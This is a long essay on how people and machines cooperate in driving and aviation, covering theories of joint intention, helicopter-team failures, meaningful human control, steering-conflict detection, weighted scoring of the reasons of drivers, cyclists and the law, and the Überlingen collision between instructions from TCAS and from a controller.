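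The convoy can still break up. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up his intention to lead B there, and nothing stops him from speeding away. If B recognises the road, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, either driver may mistakenly think that one has. For example, if B stops because of engine trouble, A may drive on, believing that B now knows the way.

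Levesque and colleagues start their definition with a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q*, its reason for wanting *p*, no longer holds. For a program, "believing" something can mean storing it as true.

We might try to extend this to two agents by replacing each belief with a mutual belief. But suppose that A alone discovers that he can't lead B home. He must drop the goal, so the two no longer have it in common. Yet they don't mutually believe that it is impossible, and that kind of mutual belief was supposed to be the only thing that could end the commitment. Levesque and colleagues therefore introduce a "weak goal". An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is in one of three states:

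- it doesn't believe that *p* is true, and wants *p* to become true;
- it believes that *p* is true, and wants this to be mutually believed;
- it believes that *p* will never be true, and wants that to be mutually believed.

Two agents have a **joint persistent goal** to achieve *p*, relative to a condition *q*, if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that they both want it to be. They must also keep mutually believing that each has *p* at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that *q* no longer holds.

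So an agent who privately finds out that the goal is achieved or impossible can stop pursuing it but must tell its partner. In the convoy, B has to signal when he knows his way home, and until he does, A can assume that B is still following. If the truck drivers bound for Rotterdam had had such a goal, those who noticed the missed exit would have had to tell the rest as well as turning off themselves. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) developed the theory further. An MIT OpenCourseWare note on the paper lists three occasions for telling the team: when it has reached its goal, when it can't reach it, and when the goal has become irrelevant.

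Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a related theory, SharedPlans, which covers in more detail how a group divides its work. The members can start with only a partial plan and fill in the details as they go. They can assign parts of the task to individuals or subgroups, or contract an action out to someone else. Each member intends to do its own part and intends that the others succeed in theirs, which gives it a reason to help them and avoid interfering. Grosz and Kraus designed the theory to have the features that Bratman requires of cooperation.

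### Helicopters that waited forever

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a team of programs that flew up to eight attack helicopters in a military training simulator without a general model of teamwork. On a typical mission, the helicopters flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts inspected the battle position. When the scouts reported back, the others moved forward to attack.

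The programmers had written a coordination plan for each situation they expected. One plan, for example, had a scout inform the waiting helicopters once it had finished scouting. This worked with two or three helicopters and few enemy vehicles. As the missions grew, the teams failed repeatedly in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996:

- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
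- A scout that was the only helicopter to reach the holding area inspected the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed.
- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
- A helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle but didn't inform the others, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.
- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to infer that the mission couldn't continue.

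Tambe and his colleagues first wrote more coordination plans, but they could add them only after each new failure, and the plans were hard to reuse for other tasks. Tambe then built STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork based on joint persistent goals, with some ideas from SharedPlans. Each program now had an explicit record of the team's goals and plans, and of who was taking part in them. A commander that ended an engagement therefore had to inform the others, because this was part of ending the team's commitment. The rules were not specific to helicopters, and Tambe also used them for transport missions with up to sixteen pilots and for simulated football.

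The duty to tell the team covers the commander and the destroyed vehicle, but not the first crash, because a wrecked helicopter can't send a message. Levesque and colleagues had assumed, for simplicity, that the agents could always reach mutual belief. Under STEAM, team members also monitor one another and can reassign a role when somebody fails to perform it. They don't report everything, since sending messages can use up resources or be risky. Each program weighs those drawbacks against the danger that the team will lose coherence.

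These failures are good evidence that machines need an explicit representation of what the team is doing. We can learn less from them about conflicting values, because the pilots in a company had the same mission and commander, and none had a different view of what the attack was for.

### What would make a machine cooperative?

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with technology, usually starts with the people. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extend the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on joint activity to teams. They argue that joint activity rests on a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to make coordination easier for one another. Participants must also be able to predict each other's attitudes and actions, which they do by relying on common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they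 share.

The compact covers actions that one controller takes only to make the other's job easier. The driver on the motorway can tap the indicator early to give the system more time to find a gap. The system can begin the lane change gently so that she has time to object.

The human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch and colleagues drew up a list of what makes a machine cooperative. They doubted that cooperation has a strict definition, and followed Wittgenstein, who had argued that no single definition covers everything we call a game. They instead listed attributes that are generally important:

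| Attribute | What it could mean for the lane change |
|---|---|
| Enough ability to work at higher levels of automation | The car can find a gap and steer by itself |
| Intuitive interaction | The driver can ask with a tap on the indicator |
| Compatible goals and values | Driver and car accept similar risks to save time |
| Compatible representations of action | Both treat "move right" as the same manoeuvre |
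| Abilities and intentions that each can follow and predict | The driver knows when the car will move, and the car can detect that she is about to steer |
| Control that can shift between them | She can take over halfway and hand back later |
| A way to settle conflicts | The car has a procedure for when she resists |
| A balance of flexibility and stability | The car adapts to her without becoming erratic |

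Since these attributes form a cluster, a machine might lack one and still be fairly cooperative. The list therefore supports the view that compatible values matter, but not the view that cooperation requires them. Compatible values also need not be identical, just as the sub-plans of Bratman's house painters need not be. A car has values only in the sense that its designers have made some outcomes count for more than others. In the steering game, the machine's only values were a target and a number for how heavily its effort counted.

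### Does the machine intend anything?

A sceptic may object that we have used the word "intention" too freely. The car's software stores a target and reduces the distance to it. It doesn't care whether the car gets there, and nobody can sensibly accuse it of breaking a promise. Bratman says that not all agents with goals are planning agents, so having a target isn't enough to have an intention.

We could reply by defining an intention by what it does. Bratman already identifies shared intention by its role in thought and action, but he is writing about human minds, so applying this to software goes further than he does. We would then check whether the machine's stored goal works like the plan to visit Boston. A simple lane-keeping system fails this test because it only corrects the car's position from moment to moment. A system heading for a particular exit comes closer. It has to find a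 way into the exit lane, rejects an overtaking manoeuvre that would make it miss the exit, and keeps to its route unless the traffic changes. To share the driver's intention, it would also have to represent what she intends and support her part in it. A system that only registers a tap on the indicator hardly does this.

Engineers can test the functional reading, but it is hard to say what it should exclude. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) counts door handles and emergency exit signs among the agents that make promises. If we apply the reading that broadly, a driver who is told that her car shares her intention learns little about what to expect from the car.

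Another reply is that the machine doesn't need intentions, as long as it supports those that people share. Painters may need a ladder, for example, even though it doesn't intend to paint the house. On this view, the lane change involves the intentions of the driver, her passengers, the people in the surrounding cars and the engineers who designed the system. Most of them will never meet, but Gilbert allows for joint commitments among people who don't know of each other as individuals. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro criticises theories built on duets and house painting for failing to explain activities like Wikipedia, which involve very large numbers of people. Such activities can include people who aren't committed to them, so perhaps a machine's lack of commitment doesn't rule it out either.

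This reply is the most modest and seems the easiest to defend for today's cars. But it doesn't specify whose intentions the machine should support when people disagree, which is a question for the tracking condition of meaningful human control.

A third position is that a machine can assist but can't be a partner. Gilbert doesn't discuss machines in these papers, but her account gives the position some support. If people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts, a partner must be able to owe something and to demand something. When the system abandons a lane change without warning, the driver may get angry at it, but she has to complain to the manufacturer. If the car chimes because she has let go of the wheel, the demand comes from the people who put the chime there. Bratman's string quartet is a counterexample. If its members, who admire Ayn Rand, can play together without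 owing each other anything, then being unable to owe anything doesn't disqualify a machine.

The dispute probably matters less for the lane change than for what happens after an accident. Levesque and colleagues show that part of what Gilbert treats as an obligation, such as not abandoning one's partner without warning, can be written as a rule for a program. The driver is safer with a car that always warns her, whether or not it owes her the warning. But if a car can't owe anything, it can't bear any responsibility when she is hurt, and calling it her partner shouldn't lead us to expect less of its manufacturer.

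### Promises and registers

Burgess developed promise theory in connection with CFEngine, software that manages computers in data centres without directing each one remotely. The theory's basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. A lane-changing system can promise to steer right when it finds a gap, but not that the van behind will leave one. One agent can influence another only if the first makes an offer and the second accepts it. If the offer is *b*₁ and the acceptance is *b*₂, the influence is limited to their overlap:

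*b* = *b*₁ ∩ *b*₂

If the system offers to change lanes and to overtake, but the driver accepts only lane changes, overtaking isn't part of the arrangement. If the system changes lanes without asking, Burgess would call that an imposition, like throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. He thinks impositions generally work badly, because the receiver may not notice them or have any reason to go along with them.

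Burgess's agents are less closely bound than Gilbert's. The receiver always has the final say, and if it relies on a promise that the other agent doesn't keep, it should have arranged an alternative. This is good advice for an engineer designing a backup. Burgess treats culpability as a separate, human judgement, and he says that an agent with no alternative has in effect promised away its independence. If his advice were used as a rule about blame, it would favour Mr Bos, who fired his drivers for relying on the truck in front.

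*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that connecting AI agents based on language models to one another and to software tools doesn't determine which commitments they share, who is responsible for a subtask, or what happens when one of them can't do its part. Tambe's helicopters had the same problem. A language model may also give a plausible account of what a person intends without keeping that account consistent or revising it when the evidence changes. Mirsky and colleagues suggest letting the model propose interpretations and tracking goals, beliefs and commitments in a separate, explicit record. Their report is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

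Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, have built a small version of such a record for factories. They want to prevent three failures. Engineers may turn someone's goal into machine settings and discard the reason for it. Two systems may pursue conflicting goals without exchanging information about them. A system may also keep working on an order after the customer has cancelled it, and the irrelevance clause in a joint persistent goal addresses this situation.

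Markaj and colleagues' software stores each intention as a goal, a general strategy, a set of requirements and the context in which the intention is valid. A language model translates ordinary sentences into this form using a fixed vocabulary. A conventional program then compares each new intention with those already registered, before any machine acts on it. In the one simulated example they report, a production scheduler registered a batch that would draw about 92 per cent of peak load from 14:00 to 16:00, while an energy manager registered a limit of 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The program flagged the conflict and proposed delaying the batch until 17:00 or reducing its demand. It can only advise, so a person or the system responsible for the batch has to accept the change.

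The example shows that a register can catch a conflict before it causes trouble. But the program only had to compare two numbers for the same hours, so the example is weak evidence for the researchers' broader claim that the method needs no rules written in advance to find conflicts.

*Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, identifies two difficulties for any such register. A computer that compares the meanings of "I support Plan A" and "I oppose Plan A" may rate them as similar, although they pull a group in opposite directions. People also have goals and preferences they haven't expressed, and others can't respond to these until they do. The woman on the river road never told her car that she gives cyclists plenty of room, so even if the car had kept a register of intentions, her rule wouldn't have been in it, and the software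 would have found no conflict to report.

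## How can one system follow the intentions of several people?

Even if the woman on the river road had told her car to give cyclists plenty of room, the car would still have to account for other people's wishes. The cyclist may want more room than she would leave, and her passenger may be late for a train. The legislature has set a passing distance, and the manufacturer has programmed the car to hold the middle of its lane. The theory of meaningful human control is about whose reasons a system should follow in such cases, and engineers have tried to turn it into rules and formulas.

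### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Critics argued that having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions isn't enough. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target that a computer proposes is part of the chain, but he can hardly judge whether the target is a soldier or a farmer. If the weapon kills a farmer, it may also be unclear who should be held responsible, since the officer didn't pick the target and the programmers never knew about it.

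The phrase stayed vague in that debate. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven explained it more fully, using the two conditions that John met as leader of the platoon, and suggested that it could apply to cars as well. One condition, tracing, concerns the people who answer for the system. The other, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including their reasons for not acting.

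We can check whether a system tracks a reason by imagining that the reason had been different. If a council lowers the speed limit outside a school from 50 to 30 km/h, a car that slows down because it reads the new sign tracks the council's reason. A car that passes the school just as slowly because its battery is nearly empty does not, since it would have done the same under the old limit.

The councillors in this example help to control a car they have never seen, because the system is defined broadly to include the roads, signs, laws and people as well as the vehicle. A sign reflects a reason held by the people who put it up, and a minimum following distance in the software reflects a reason held by its designer. These people control the car in the same broad sense as the person who called out directions to the table carriers, but they gave theirs long before the journey.

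Defining control by Michon's layers would set a lower standard. A passenger who told a car to take her home would control it because it went there, even if it drove badly around cyclists on the way. Calvert and colleagues describe meaningful human control as both more demanding and more lenient than direct control. It is more demanding because a driver with both hands on the wheel may lack it if she doesn't understand what the car will do. It is more lenient because a car that nobody is supervising can be under meaningful human control if it reliably follows people's reasons.

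The theory doesn't specify which reasons of which people are relevant in a given situation. An engineer has to settle that before building anything.

### A leader with conditions

Calvert and colleagues suggest that the leader of a truck platoon should control a following truck only as long as the leader's reasons are compatible with those of that truck's driver. When they stop being compatible, the truck should switch to its own driver's reasons. Under this rule, the trucks behind John would have taken the signposted exit for Rotterdam by themselves, even if their drivers had noticed nothing. Calvert and colleagues point out the apparent paradox that more automation would have given these drivers more control.

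The rule works even though John keeps his plan secret, because each truck only has to compare its own driver's route with what the platoon is doing. But a programmer would have to decide what "compatible" means. If it means having the same destination, the trucks would have followed John into the provincial town, because he was also going to Europort. Requiring the same exits would break up the platoon over every harmless detour. A limit on the delay, such as ten minutes, might be a sensible compromise, but then the truck has to predict how long John's detour will take.

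The rule also protects a driver's plan whether or not the plan is good. If John had been right about a long queue at the signposted exit, the trucks would have left a leader who knew better and joined the queue.

### Detecting disagreement at the steering wheel

Software can compare two routes if it has both, but a driver who decides to change lanes often doesn't tell the car, so the car has to infer the decision. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) presents an early method for doing this that uses the forces at the steering wheel.

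They multiply the torque that each controller applies to the wheel, τ, by the car's sideways speed, *ẏ*:

*p* = τ*ẏ*

They call the result pseudo-power. It is positive if the car is moving the way that controller is steering, and negative if the car is moving the other way. The software averages it over a short period, for the driver and for the lane-keeping system separately, and the two signs give four states:

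| | Car moves the way the driver steers | Car moves against the driver's steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Car moves the way the system steers** | Driver leads and the system cooperates | System leads, and the driver either yields or resists |
| **Car moves against the system's steering** | Driver leads and the system resists | Neither steers actively |

When the driver is leading against the system's resistance, the system gradually weakens its own steering. Once the steering falls to 30 per cent of its normal strength, the software treats this as a sign that she wants to change lanes and moves its target to the middle of the next lane. Unlike the controllers in the steering game, which could only adjust how hard they steered, this system can change its target.

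Nishimura and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with five men aged 22 or 23 in each of two scenarios. They compared it with driving unaided and with a simpler system, which switched lanes whenever the car was less than 1.5 seconds from crossing the line. In the first scenario, the drivers' average error in keeping to the middle of the lane was 0.35 metres without help, 0.22 with the new method and 0.11 with the simpler system. In the second, the two systems did about equally well. The new method had the advantage of changing its steering force smoothly, whereas the simpler system changed it abruptly. With so few drivers, all young men, we can't conclude much about which system most people would prefer.

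The method also misclassifies one kind of conflict. If the driver and the system steer equally hard in opposite directions, the car goes straight and its sideways speed is zero. Both products are then zero, which the method's thresholds classify as cooperation led by the driver. In the steering game, this is when the car hits the obstacle. Real forces seldom cancel out exactly, but the signal weakens as they get closer to doing so. Even a clear signal only shows that the driver disagrees, not whether she is changing lanes, avoiding a pothole or reaching for her phone.

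### Merging plans and switching authority

Blending two steering angles can send a car into a box that both controllers are steering to avoid. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) combines plans instead. When the driver intervenes, the software puts her actions into words, such as strong braking or steering to the left, and adds a description of her state, such as where she is looking. It also reduces the automated system's planned path to a phrase such as "drive forward" or "stop". OpenAI's o3, a model that processes images and text, receives these descriptions and three camera images taken half a second apart. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then chooses her plan, the machine's plan or a combination.

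In one example, someone opens the door of a parked car, and the driver steers left across a solid yellow line while there is oncoming traffic. The model infers that she wants to get around the door. It merges her plan with the more cautious automated one and treats crossing the line as a brief exception until the car can return to its lane. In a second mode, the system prompts the driver for help when its candidate paths differ too much from one another or change too much from moment to moment.

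Nguyen and colleagues first tested the system in a driving simulator with a mock human, whose plans were correct in a fixed share of cases. They compared it with a system that always obeyed the human and with a set of if-then rules written by a language model. The table shows how often each made the right choice:

| Share of correct human plans | Always obey the human | If-then rules | SAFe-Copilot |
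|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 59% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 93% |
| 25% | 25% | 62% | 90% |

SAFe-Copilot never rejected a correct human plan, whereas the rules often did, partly because they prohibited crossing a solid line even when it was safe.

They then showed 40 scenarios in an online survey and received 38 responses. Participants agreed with the system's choice in 92 per cent of cases. When asked what they would have done, they gave the same plan in 76.9 per cent of cases and called the system's plan better than their own in another 8.8 per cent. They found the system's plan unacceptable in 5.3 per cent. This is encouraging, but the participants saw the same three images and written description as the model, so they would probably have missed whatever these left out. They also saw the system's plan before they said what they would have done. On average they were 26 years old and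 had been driving for about three years. Nobody asked how the cyclist or the oncoming driver would have judged the plan.

Adding SAFe-Copilot and human input to an automated driver reduced its collision rate from 46.1 to 38.9 per cent and raised its route completion from 65.5 to 74.2 per cent on a standard set of simulated driving tasks. The improvement is considerable, but a car that collides in more than a third of difficult situations is still far from safe. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive tests with people intervening live to future work.

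Other designers let only one controller act at a time and calculate when to switch. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) start with a machine in control and a person who may override it. Δ is the amount by which future losses would fall if the person took over. Switching imposes a loss *h* on her in effort and attention, and requesting a handover imposes a loss *a* on the machine. If the machine makes no request, she overrides it only with probability *p*, because she may be tired or trust it too much.

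If she has to act alone, the expected saving is *p*Δ − *h*. If the machine requests the handover and she accepts, the saving is Δ − *h* − *a*. Acting alone is therefore worthwhile if Δ is at least *h*/*p*, and it is better than an agreed handover if Δ is at most *a*/(1 − *p*). Both can be true only if

*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*)

If *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If the person is less likely than that to step in, the designer shouldn't rely on her to do so unprompted, and the machine may need to alert her.

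Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on a simulated drone that descends to a set height in three seconds, with a simulated human as its partner. The total cost was 40.5, which is 6 per cent lower than when the human always had control (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than when the machine did (45.6). The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35 and 47 per cent, which don't match its own results. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the error grew too large had the highest cost, 55.3. The method chooses the better controller at each moment, but it assumes that both controllers have the same goal.

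### A machine that has to learn what someone wants

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a model called an assistance game, in which the machine's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The machine has to learn them from what she does, and she may act partly to teach it.

Suppose the car on the river road initially estimates a 20 per cent chance that its driver wants to give the cyclist extra room. Moving over is worth +1 to her if she does and −1 if she doesn't, and staying in the middle of the lane is worth 0. The expected value of moving over without asking is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the car shouldn't do that. If it can ask her, and the interruption subtracts 0.1 from the value, asking is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is better than either moving over or staying put without asking.

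Now suppose she nudges the wheel to the left before the car can ask. Let us say that 90 per cent of drivers who want more room would do this, and 10 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants more room is now

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Moving over is now worth 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, so the car moves over. The machine in the steering game would have cancelled most of her nudge because its target was fixed. In an assistance game, the machine uses the nudge as evidence about what the target should be.

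The result depends on the assumed percentages. If many drivers also jerk the wheel when startled, the same nudge is weaker evidence, and a car that doesn't allow for this will draw the wrong conclusion. The basic game also includes only one person. Even if the car learns perfectly that its driver is in a hurry, it learns nothing about the cyclist, because the cyclist can't nudge the steering wheel.

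### Scoring the reasons of several people

To take the cyclist into account, engineers have tried to give each reason a number. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree and calculate it for a car that wants to overtake a cyclist:

control = tracking + tracing

tracking = safety + duration

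tracing = knowledge × capacity

The safety score represents a general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. If *w*₁ is the car's distance from the cyclist, *w*₂ its distance from the centre line and *v* its speed, then

safety = [log(*a*₁*w*₁/*v*) + log(*a*₂*w*₂/*v*)] / *b*

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and *b* are adjustable constants, and the software limits the result to between 0 and 1. The duration score represents the driver's wish for a short trip. It depends mostly on how long the car takes to get past the cyclist, and partly on how close it stays to the driver's preferred speed. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and rises towards 1 with every cyclist the car encounters. With the settings that Calvert and Mecacci chose, capacity is simply the share of encounters without a conflict. The car overtakes when

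2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > duration

The duration score falls while the car is stuck behind the cyclist, so under this rule the car becomes less careful the longer it waits. Suppose knowledge times capacity is 0.8. If the duration score is 0.8, the safety score has to exceed 0.5 before the car overtakes. Once the duration score has fallen to 0.4, a safety score just above 0.25 is enough. Many human drivers behave like this, but it isn't obvious that a car should copy them.

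Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters between a car and a cyclist who rode at 4 metres per second and weaved from side to side. The car's preferred speed was 12 metres per second, and it couldn't abandon a pass once it had begun. Sometimes the cyclist swerved into its path, and they would collide unless the car took evasive action. After each such conflict, the car aimed to leave slightly more room. Over successive encounters, these conflicts became rarer, the car got past sooner and the control score rose.

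Part of that rise comes from how the knowledge score is defined, because it goes up with every encounter even if the car learns nothing. The safety formula as printed also can't have produced the results. The gaps are at most about a metre and the car is always faster than the cyclist, so with both *a*₁ and *a*₂ set to 1, both logarithms are negative. The safety score would then always be 0, and the car would never overtake.

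A more basic problem is that the score adds its main parts together, so a car can make up for passing dangerously by passing quickly. Good tracing can also make up for poor tracking, although the theory requires both. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that choosing a sum was arbitrary. They also left out laws and social norms as too complex to quantify.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) include the law by adding a policymaker. Their example comes from a real incident in which a Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with a no-passing line, while a human driver overtook illegally. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car close behind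 her.

Their software compares several possible paths. For each person *i*, it calculates a score *S*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well a path *T* satisfies that person's reasons, averaged over the whole path. It multiplies each score by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds them up:

*S*(*T*) = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)

The weights add up to 1. *B* is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal, falls as they become more unequal, and reaches 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

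Suryana and colleagues compared four paths for a car behind a cyclist, which could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With more weight on the cyclist, the large gap scored highest, and with more weight on the policymaker, the car stayed behind the cyclist. Small changes in the weights could make the car switch abruptly between paths.

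Oddly, the closest pass wins when everyone counts equally, perhaps because of how the formulas score time and distance. Once the driver's patience has run out, each further second behind the cyclist lowers the driver's score by about 18 per cent. Each metre by which the car comes too close lowers the cyclist's safety score by the same proportion, and each metre over the centre line does the same to the policymaker's score. The framework therefore treats a second of one person's time like a metre of another's safety, even before anyone sets the weights. The paper gives no ethical argument for doing so.

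The balance factor can't change which path wins, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the formula gives a *B* of 0.40 (the paper prints 0.487), and all four scores shrink by the same proportion. The factor only has an effect if somebody's weight is exactly 0, which makes every path score 0, or if a designer uses it to compare different sets of weights.

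### A driver in a hurry, a cyclist and a law

A smaller example that we can calculate by hand shows how much depends on the weights. A driver in a hurry comes up behind a cyclist who wants two metres of room. We assume the law requires 1.5. The car can pass immediately at one metre, wait ten seconds for a gap in oncoming traffic and pass at 1.5 metres, or wait thirty seconds for a wider stretch of road and pass at two.

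The driver's score starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over a forty-second wait. The cyclist's score is the room she gets divided by the room she wants. The law's score is 1 if the pass is legal and 0 if it isn't.

| Manoeuvre | Driver | Cyclist | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past now | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wait 10 seconds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wait 30 seconds | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

We multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

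| Weights (driver, cyclist, law) | Squeeze past now | Wait 10 seconds | Wait 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | **0.83** | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.85** |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.55 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | **0.85** | 0.78 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the car waits ten seconds. If the cyclist's weight is more than twice the driver's, the car waits thirty seconds. If the driver's weight is large enough, the car breaks the law, because the formula weighs the law against the driver's hurry like any other wish.

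The result also depends on how we score compliance with the law. Suryana and colleagues use a sliding scale, on which a small violation lowers the score only slightly. If we do the same and give the illegal pass a compliance score of 1/1.5, or 0.67, its total in the third row rises from 0.70 to 0.83. It now beats the ten-second wait, although nobody's weight has changed. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing.

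We could instead treat the law as a limit and rule out the illegal pass before calculating anything. The weights would then determine only how long the car waits, so it would not pass illegally however great the hurry.

### Should a system respond to as many reasons as possible?

Calvert and colleagues recommend that designers make as many relevant reasons available as they can, and that every part of a system respond to as many of the available ones as possible. This is good advice for John's platoon, but it is less helpful when the reasons conflict.

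Suppose two passengers in the car are also in a hurry. Their reasons are surely relevant, so we give all five parties a weight of one fifth. The three people in a hurry now have a combined weight of 0.6, while the cyclist and the law have 0.2 each, as in the third row of the table. With the sliding scale for the law, the car used to wait ten seconds, but now it squeezes past illegally. The car responds to more reasons than before, but the cyclist is worse off because the car she met happened to be full.

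We could avoid this by giving everyone in the car a single weight between them, however many they are, but somebody would still have to decide whose reasons count and how much. Suryana and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights, but they suggest that regulators could use a framework like theirs to check a car's planned behaviour without seeing the manufacturer's source code. A regulator could work backwards from the chosen path to learn something about the weights. In our example, with the law scored as all or nothing, a car that squeezes past must give the driver more weight than the cyclist's weight plus four times the law's, and a regulator might well refuse to approve it.

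Fixed weights may be the wrong tool in any case. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral thesis that develops this work, reports interviews with experts on automated vehicles. The experts' reasons depended on context and didn't behave like fixed values or separate cost terms. A driver's hurry matters more if she is taking someone to hospital than if she is late for lunch. A car could use different weights for the two trips, but it would need information about the purpose of each, and every driver would then have a motive to claim an emergency. Suryana treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, and expects that nobody will ever be able to say a system is fully under such control.

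A system can also follow a bad plan perfectly, as the platoon did with John's. A driver who wants to frighten a cyclist has a reason for passing close, and a car that responded to it would track his reason very well. Defenders of the theory can reply that this reason isn't relevant. That seems right, but deciding which reasons are relevant then involves most of the moral judgement, and a designer can't work out which ones to exclude from the advice to respond to as many relevant reasons as possible.

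The second half of the advice is easier to defend, because a system can consider a reason without acting on it. For example, SAFe-Copilot uses the driver's plan as evidence of what she has seen, but rejects the plan if it looks dangerous.

Making some reasons impossible to outweigh, as we did with the passing distance, protects the cyclist from a car full of people in a hurry. But such a limit can also defeat its own purpose. A car that treated the no-passing line as absolute would follow the cyclist at 5 km/h until the line ended. Neither the driver nor the cyclist wants that, and the people who painted the line may not have wanted it either.

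## Which norms should people and machines share on the road?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger plane and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew was following instructions from a machine and the other from an air traffic controller, and aviation rules didn't clearly establish which took priority.

### Two instructions over Lake Constance

The cargo plane, a Boeing 757, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. The passenger plane, a Tupolev 154, was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at a right angle, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

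Each plane also carried TCAS, a device that detects other aircraft nearby. It first gives a warning about traffic and then, if the danger persists, a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend. The devices on two converging planes coordinate these advisories, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

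| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies within seconds |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
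| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

A pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit who had no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The planes collided at 34,890 feet.

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus to another airport. Technicians had taken the main telephone lines and a visual collision alert out of service that night. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two planes converging and tried eleven times to phone him. All this explains why the planes came so close, but they could still have missed each other.

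### Which instruction comes first?

Either of two simple rules would have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS over the controller, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated this for the investigators and found the planes would have passed safely. If both crews had obeyed the controller over TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level, since he had given it no instruction, and the Tupolev would have passed below. The BFU concluded that his instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted.

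The crews only needed to follow the same rule, just as the driver and the machine need to pass an obstacle on the same side. But the two rules aren't equally good. A controller can help only if he has noticed the danger, and this one gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the other plane and didn't know what TCAS had advised. The two TCAS devices, by contrast, were exchanging data and had chosen compatible manoeuvres.

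The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, although it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. One International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) document left the choice to the pilots' best judgement. The Boeing's operator had based its training on clear American guidance. The BFU counted the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

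Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey TCAS whatever the controller says. ICAO now requires this unless it would endanger the aircraft, and forbids pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same rule.

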